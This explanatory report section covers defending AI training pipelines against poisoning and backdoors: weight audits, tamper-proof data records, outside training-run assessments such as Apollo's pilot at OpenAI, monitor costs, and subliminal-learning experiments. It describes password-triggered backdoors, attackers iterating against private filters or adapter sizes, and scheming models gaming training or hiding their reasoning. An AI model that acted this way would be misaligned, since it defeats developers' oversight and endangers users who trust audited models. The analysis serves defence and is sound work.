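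Suppose first that the developer audits each finished model but can't stop somebody from replacing it afterwards. The attacker doesn't need to poison any data. They can fine-tune a separate copy, or add a hidden instruction to the system prompt, and deploy that version without any auditor seeing it. Better auditing doesn't help, because this is an ordinary computer security problem. Much of the industry may well be in this position today.

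If the developer prevents such swaps but keeps no reliable record of the training data, the attacker has to get a hidden behaviour past the audit of the finished weights. Such audits have failed even when the auditors knew roughly what to look for, and a behaviour triggered by an arbitrary password is about the hardest kind to find. The auditors may have some advantages, such as the chance to train the model further after the attacker has finished. They could plant several passwords of their own and train the model to ignore them, hoping it also learns to ignore the attacker's. Nobody knows whether that would work reliably. Auditing without a data record is therefore a reasonable stopgap but doesn't look sustainable as models become more capable.

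The developer's position is strongest if it also keeps a tamper-proof record of everything that goes into training. An attacker then has to put the poison where somebody may read it, and auditors can start from suspicious data instead of guessing. This looks like the only one of these arrangements worth relying on in the long run, although an attacker could still try to write data that the developer's filters accept. The developer has reason to restrict access to those filters, because an attacker who can run them privately can keep trying until something passes. Like other secret tests, restricted filters make an attack harder but don't guarantee that it will fail.

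### Assessing the whole training run

Some evaluators want access to this kind of evidence to help detect scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, argues in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) that a scheming model can pass a final audit if it behaves well whenever it might be caught and nobody understands its reasoning well enough to detect the scheming. An earlier version of the same model may be less careful. If a model openly reasoned about gaming its training at the halfway point but had stopped by the end, it may have abandoned the goal or merely learned to hide it, and a test of the final version can't show which happened.

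Apollo divides the assessments by what the evaluator sees:

- In checkpoint evaluations, the evaluator tests intermediate versions of the model, or sends tests for the developer to run.
- In data inspections, the evaluator examines the fine-tuning data, the tasks and reward signals used in reinforcement learning, and the model's attempts at those tasks.
- In process reviews, the developer discloses what it changed during the run and why.

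Data inspections matter because a test can only show that a model games that test. Gaming its real training tasks would be more worrying, because training would then have rewarded the model for doing so. Process reviews cover the developer's own interventions. A developer who responds to alarming reasoning by adding examples of nicer-sounding reasoning may, after doing this often enough, end up training the model to hide its reasoning, even though each dataset could look harmless on its own.

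Unlike a scheming model, a model with a planted backdoor has no reason to become more careful as training goes on. Intermediate versions of the model help less if the trigger is a secret phrase, because every version will seem normal without it. If an auditor had already found the behaviour, the intermediate versions would still help them work out when it entered the model, and so which data to read.

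Apollo argues that outsiders should do this work because developers have little commercial reason to look for a problem that users won't notice, and because nobody can verify a developer's assurance about its private data. These arguments depend on the developer supplying genuine checkpoints and records. A dishonest developer could falsify its account of its interventions or test a different model from the one it claims to be training. The evaluator would need commitments to the checkpoints, and some proof that each one led to the next.

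The first assessments of this kind are under way. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months and examine, among other things, whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers' control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that give Apollo access to selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions. Another evaluator, METR, will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. This is much more access than outside testers normally get, but Apollo's is limited to selected checkpoints and relevant data, and a reviewer who sees only part of the data can't rule out poisoned examples in the rest.

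### Confidentiality and volume

The most obvious objection to letting outsiders read training data and methods is that they are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Apollo distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as the data, from those that someone could pass on in a sentence, such as a detail of the algorithm. A developer can protect the data by keeping it on its own machines and limiting how much leaves them. Short secrets are harder to protect, and for these Apollo relies mainly on legal agreements like those financial auditors already sign. It also suggests starting with old training runs, or with the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently.

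Alternatively, the evaluator could write instructions for an AI monitor, and the developer would run it on the data and report the scores. The evaluator would never see the data, but would have to trust the developer to run the monitor honestly and on all of it. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could replace that trust. If proving that a small monitor had read one example took 41 seconds, as in *zkLLMPoT*, covering a fine-tuning set of 100,000 short examples would take about 47 days on one chip, or about one day on 47 chips.

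In the OpenAI pilot, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can say how the removal affects its conclusions. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints that the assessors' access is much narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. One critic noted that the assessors cannot read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

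There is also too much training data for people to read. The largest model in Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments trained on 260 billion tokens, or very roughly 200 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, would need more than 6,000 working years to read them all, and frontier models train on far more. An AI monitor could read all of the data. For a model of the same size, reading takes about a third as much computing as training, so a monitor a tenth of the size could read every token once with about a thirtieth of the computing used for training.

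False alarms are a harder problem than reading all the data. If the documents are about as long as the poisoned ones in that experiment, 260 billion tokens make roughly 150 million documents. A monitor with the error rates reported in the study of secret loyalties would flag about 3 million harmless documents, along with 100 of the 250 poisoned ones. A stronger monitor could recheck the flagged documents, and people could read the ones it still flagged. The coding company's supplier used perhaps 100,000 examples, so volume is not a serious obstacle in that case.

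### Data that looks harmless

All of this assumes that a careful reader would recognise poisoned data. Reinforcement learning and synthetic datasets already make that difficult, because models write much of the data, and some of it may carry information that no reader can see. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported what they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) re-examines it.

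In these experiments, researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They keep only answers that consist entirely of correctly formatted three-digit numbers. Then they fine-tune a second model, the student, on 10,000 of these lists and ask it for its favourite animal. The student often says cats, even though a person or an AI monitor reading the data would find only numbers.

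Nief and colleagues found that the effect is real but fragile. It was strongest when they trained adapters of a certain size, which varied by animal, and it vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. It didn't appear with dolphins or in Llama 3.1. It also depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. A Qwen model trained with its default system prompt mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers with that prompt and about 13% without it. Before training, the figure was 8.9%.

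The researchers conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to transmit behaviour. That is fair, but only partly reassuring for the company, because many suppliers deliver adapters and can try different adapter sizes until one transmits the behaviour. Dependence on the system prompt can also make the trait harder to find. When the researchers trained a Qwen model with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT, it mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt and in 0.9% under its usual one. The prompt worked much like a backdoor trigger, and an auditor who tested the model only under the usual prompt would have missed the trait.

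So far, these results mostly concern favourite animals. A liking for wolves is very different from code that contacts an attacker's host under particular conditions, and nobody in these experiments tried to transmit anything like that. An attacker with access to a half-trained model might be able to design more effective data by measuring how that model responds to each example. A developer therefore has good reason to vet data created during a run more strictly than data fixed beforehand.

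A record of the data's origin can help a reviewer find a trait that reading the data would miss. In the number experiments, the teacher's love of cats was written explicitly in its instructions. If the supplier had to record which model wrote each example, under what instructions and with what random seed, a reviewer could read the instructions and repeat the generation to confirm that they were the ones used. If the trait were in the teacher's weights, the instructions would not reveal it, and the company would also have to audit the teacher. The teacher may itself have learned from another model's output, so the company would have to trace the chain back to a model or dataset it has independent reason to trust.
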